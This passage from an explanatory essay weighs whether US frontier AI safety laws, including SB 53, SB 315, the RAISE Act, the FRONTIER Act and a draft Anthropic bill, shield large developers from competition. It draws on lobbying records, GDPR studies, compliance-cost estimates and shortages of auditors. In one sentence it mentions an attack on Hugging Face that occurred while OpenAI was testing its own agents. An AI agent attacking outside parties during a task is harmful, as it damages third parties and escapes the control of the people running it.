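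Capitol Forum reporter Rebecca Kern said in a preview of a Broadband Breakfast event that OpenAI and Anthropic both helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed. She therefore expected federal bills modelled on those laws to meet less resistance from industry. OpenAI's Chris Lehane uses the term "reverse federalism" for the strategy of setting a national standard through matching state laws before Congress acts. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes an OpenAI blueprint from June that would write those state laws into a federal one.

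Anthropic did not support every version of the state bills. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark criticised New York's bill as too broad and unclear, and warned that its fines could endanger smaller companies. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 that September. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* noted that the bill aimed to keep the burden off smaller providers.

In Illinois, both companies supported SB 315 throughout, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The House passed the bill 110 to 0. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that legislators amended the bill after requests and recommendations from Anthropic, the state's emergency agency, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a non-profit that wanted the law. The amendments moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028,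 specified who could carry out audits, protected proprietary information and clarified that the law created no civil liability. They also added registration statements and fees for large developers.

Neither news report says which party asked for which change, so the delay can't be attributed to Anthropic. The delay and the limit on liability help all the covered companies, but they don't burden smaller competitors.

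OpenAI's lobbyists were also backing regulatory provisions in the federal FRONTIER Act, according to a Washington Examiner report of 15 September cited in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter from Amuse on X. The bill's main safeguard for the largest companies is independent verification. Representative Sam Liccardo said in September that both large developers and safety advocates supported third-party auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

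### The objections to Anthropic's draft bill

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 drew much more criticism from people who want strong safety rules. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that developers could choose and pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill reasonable overall but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He objected that the government would not license the evaluators, who might then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding review.

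Nathan Calvin of Encode was harsher, arguing in comments reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft would leave the public less protected than existing law does. It appeared to stop states from suspending a dangerous model, leaving that power to the federal government. To suspend one, the Commerce Department would have to show in detail why nothing less would prevent an imminent catastrophe. The court would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, but Calvin found no instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

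Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that preemption should be narrow and that the company would revise the clause to leave states a clearer role, including over a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He defended a meaningful test in court as protection against abuse of the power to halt models. He wrote that Anthropic was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the company had said in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Calvin evidently doesn't think this draft is strong enough to qualify.

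Calvin's criticisms are evidence that the draft would protect Anthropic from the government, but they aren't evidence that it would protect the company from competitors, because OpenAI, or a start-up that grew large enough, would get the same lenient treatment. CSIS found a similar pattern in the states, where modest bills that matched industry practice became law and more demanding ones failed. So far, the political record gives more reason to worry that large companies will weaken the duties than that they will use them to keep others out.

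### Investors and smaller developers

In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz called bad government policy the main threat to small technology companies. Their venture capital firm, one of the largest investors in American start-ups, is behind the American Innovators Network, a coalition that opposed SB 315, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

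The network's director, Jeremy Kudon, told Illinois legislators that audits were an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few lawyers or none. That does not describe the companies the law covers, since a company with $500 million in revenue can afford lawyers. Kudon's better argument was that ordinary AI companies would reach $500 million as the industry grew, and that smaller companies adapting someone else's large model could count as frontier developers. A company that doubles its revenue every year would go from $50 million to $500 million in a little over three years.

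David Sacks, a venture investor who has served as President Trump's AI adviser, made a similar complaint about Anthropic's draft. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that its threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover "most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Many more companies will train models above that threshold as computing gets cheaper, but a start-up that does so could remain exempt for years if the draft keeps the revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's June framework.

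Investors' statements do not reliably show what small developers want. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, so it gains when covered companies have fewer duties. A start-up might prefer a law that binds only its larger rivals, while an investor with shares in both might prefer no law.

### Support for a rule and benefit from it

Opponents of frontier rules often treat a company's support as proof that it expects to profit. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes a leaked White House draft that blamed state AI laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". When Dario Amodei opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, the magazine *Reason* argued that the kind of rules he wanted would reduce Anthropic's competition.

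It is reasonable to suspect that companies support a safety law because it protects them from competition, but their support has other possible explanations. A company might think the rule is right, already do what it requires, or prefer it to a stricter one. Transformer interprets the companies' endorsements of SB 315 as a sign that they don't expect compliance to be onerous, which would explain their support even if the law had no effect on their competitors. Opposition is equally ambiguous. Meta would be in the same protected group as Anthropic, yet it spent heavily against AI regulation, so it evidently doesn't expect much protection.

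Only what happens after a rule is adopted can show whether it benefits a company. Researchers could check whether fewer developers reach the frontier, whether investors avoid companies approaching a threshold, or whether covered companies raise prices without losing customers. Nobody has published measurements of these effects for the frontier laws, because SB 53 is less than a year old and the other two state laws have not taken full effect.

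### Howard's objection about power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, is worried about access to AI models as well as market share. In July 2023 he responded to Anderljung and colleagues' white paper with the essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator that insists on a guarantee, in his view, will therefore keep the full model inside a few approved companies and let everyone else use only a restricted service.

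Employees with full access could study the weights, retrain the model and use it to build the next one, while outsiders fell further behind. People who wanted power would try to steal the model or take control of the companies and agencies that held it. Howard thought a licensing board that decided who could build such models might become the most powerful group in the world. He preferred open models, rules for high-risk uses and mandatory disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, so that most people could use AI to defend themselves.

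Supporters of frontier regulation reply that most attackers need only one dangerous model, and that having more defenders may not be enough to stop a pandemic in time. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that for some future models the risks of publishing weights may outweigh the benefits. They suggested achieving many of those benefits in other ways, such as by giving outside researchers special access and involving more of the public in decisions about AI. Supporters can add that the cost of training already limits the frontier to a few companies, and that a law at least lets outsiders see what those companies are doing.

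Howard wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful because "models cannot cause harm without being used". The attack on Hugging Face weakens this step in his argument, because it happened while OpenAI was testing its own agents, before any customer was involved. But his concern about unequal access looks more realistic than it did in 2023. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and chose which companies could have it, and no law required this.

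His objection applies much more strongly to some laws than to others. SB 53 doesn't limit who can train a model or publish its weights. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers register, but they would only have to file a statement and pay a fee, not get approval. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charters come much closer to what he feared, because some companies would need congressional approval and would have to renew their charters every ten years. Her plan also tries to limit their power by forbidding a company to own both the computing infrastructure and the AI systems that run on it.

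### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The best measurements of how technology regulation affects competition come from studies of the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018 and applied to companies of nearly every size. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, *Management Science*, 2023) records which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, before and after the law took effect.

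In the week after the law took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%. The concentration measure is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares, so a market with a few large suppliers scores higher than one with many small ones.

An invented example shows how this can happen even when every supplier loses business:

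| | Websites using it before | Websites using it after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large supplier | 60 | 57 | 60% | 67% |
| Medium supplier | 25 | 20 | 25% | 24% |
| Small supplier | 15 | 8 | 15% | 9% |

Total use falls by 15%, and the concentration score rises by about 15%, from 0.445 to 0.514. The large supplier has fewer customers but a bigger share of the market.

In the real data, Google and Facebook gained the most share. The overall effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, but concentration stayed higher among advertising suppliers, which regulators examined most closely. Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites and also found that Google lost less than its competitors and gained market share.

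In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that about a third of available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Other changes at the store could account for part of these declines, because the study mainly compares the same market before and after the law. Some of the lost apps may have misused people's data.

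These studies support exempting small developers from expensive duties. They are much weaker evidence on whether a law like SB 53 protects the companies it covers from competition, because SB 53 does not apply to most small companies and the GDPR did. The GDPR also restricted a resource that many advertising products depended on, whereas a duty to publish a risk framework leaves the product unchanged.

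Website owners could be liable for a supplier's violations, which made well-known suppliers seem safer. Hospitals and banks might similarly prefer an AI developer that has passed an independent audit, even if the law exempts smaller developers from audits. An exempt company would then avoid paying for an audit but lose customers. Offering small developers voluntary audits at a reasonable price would reduce this disadvantage.

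### Estimates of compliance cost

There appears to be no public estimate, with a checkable method, of what SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 costs a developer. Kudon called audits expensive but gave no figure in the published reports. In *Be It Enacted*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter post that accompanied his draft statute, Dean Ball judged that a carefully written duty to publish a safety plan would not be a major burden on large developers, since most already write one. That reasoning applies less well to a new company that has no plan yet.

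Estimates for a different part of the EU's AI Act show that compliance costs depend heavily on what a company already does. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated that a small business deploying a high-risk AI system could pay up to €400,000. That figure matches the top of a range in a study for the European Commission, which put the cost of a new quality-management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's study, replied that companies that already had such a system would pay much less. These estimates don't cover testing a frontier model for catastrophic risk.

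Continuous verification under the FRONTIER Act would cost much more than writing a framework. If a verifier assigned 15 to 20 people to one developer, as the Federal Reserve did for the largest banks, and each cost $500,000 a year, the annual bill would be $7.5 million to $10 million. The smallest developer that would have to pay averages about $1.67 billion in annual revenue, so the bill would be at most about 0.6% of its revenue. Based on these illustrative figures, a growing company would probably have more trouble finding a verifier than paying one.

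### A shortage of licensed assessors

Amuse on X accepts that the FRONTIER Act would not make small laboratories go before a licensing board, but sees a risk to competition in the market for assessors. Only "very large" developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, and today's leading developers would probably be the first clients.

Because verification is continuous, a verifier's first clients could occupy its staff indefinitely. If the government licensed three verifiers and each could serve two developers, five incumbents would leave room for one newcomer. The next would have to wait until a verifier hired more people or lost a client. Rules that keep verifiers independent of the AI industry would make hiring harder, since many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

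The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives protects the first group of developers from a shortage of verifiers better than it protects later ones. The first group has a year from the first licence to retain a verifier. A company that qualifies after that has only 90 days, and the bill doesn't extend its deadline if every verifier is full. A company that waited nine months for a verifier would miss the deadline by six months and could in theory owe $1 million a day for that time. The total would be about $180 million, nearly 11% of the smallest qualifying company's annual revenue. A court could impose less, and the company might comply by signing a contract for work that begins later. The verification section doesn't require a verifier's approval before a release, so a shortage would not automatically keep a new model off the market.

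A shortage of auditors could affect smaller companies sooner. A developer that qualifies as "large" after the law's first year has 90 days to hire a compliance auditor, who doesn't need a licence but must have experience with specialists in frontier-model safety. According to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), New York's law requires only one independent audit, when a developer becomes large enough to qualify. That spares incumbents a yearly cost, but a growing company must find an auditor as soon as it qualifies.

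People disagree about whether enough auditors exist. One opponent told an Illinois committee that SB 315 would make companies hire "auditors who don't exist" (NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as "one of the most important issues"* (2026)). The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. He may be right about compliance audits, which resemble work that accounting firms already do. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would need much rarer expertise, such as the ability to judge whether safeguards would stop a model from helping with a biological weapon.

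Europe has had a similar shortage of certifiers for medical devices. Stricter rules took effect in 2021, and many products needed new certificates from approved private bodies. By October 2022 those bodies had received about 8,100 applications and issued about 2,000 certificates. An official advisory group asked them to reserve capacity for small manufacturers and first-time applicants, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines to 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. Established manufacturers also had to wait, but many could keep selling older products in the meantime, which a new company could not do.

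The FRONTIER Act contains some measures against a shortage of verifiers. Verifiers could subcontract specialised work, and they would be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, which should encourage more organisations to enter the market. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on their number, capacity and independence. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, expects a competitive market to develop. In the meantime, Congress could protect newcomers by pausing the 90-day deadline whenever no licensed verifier has room, and have government examiners step in so that newcomers are still assessed.
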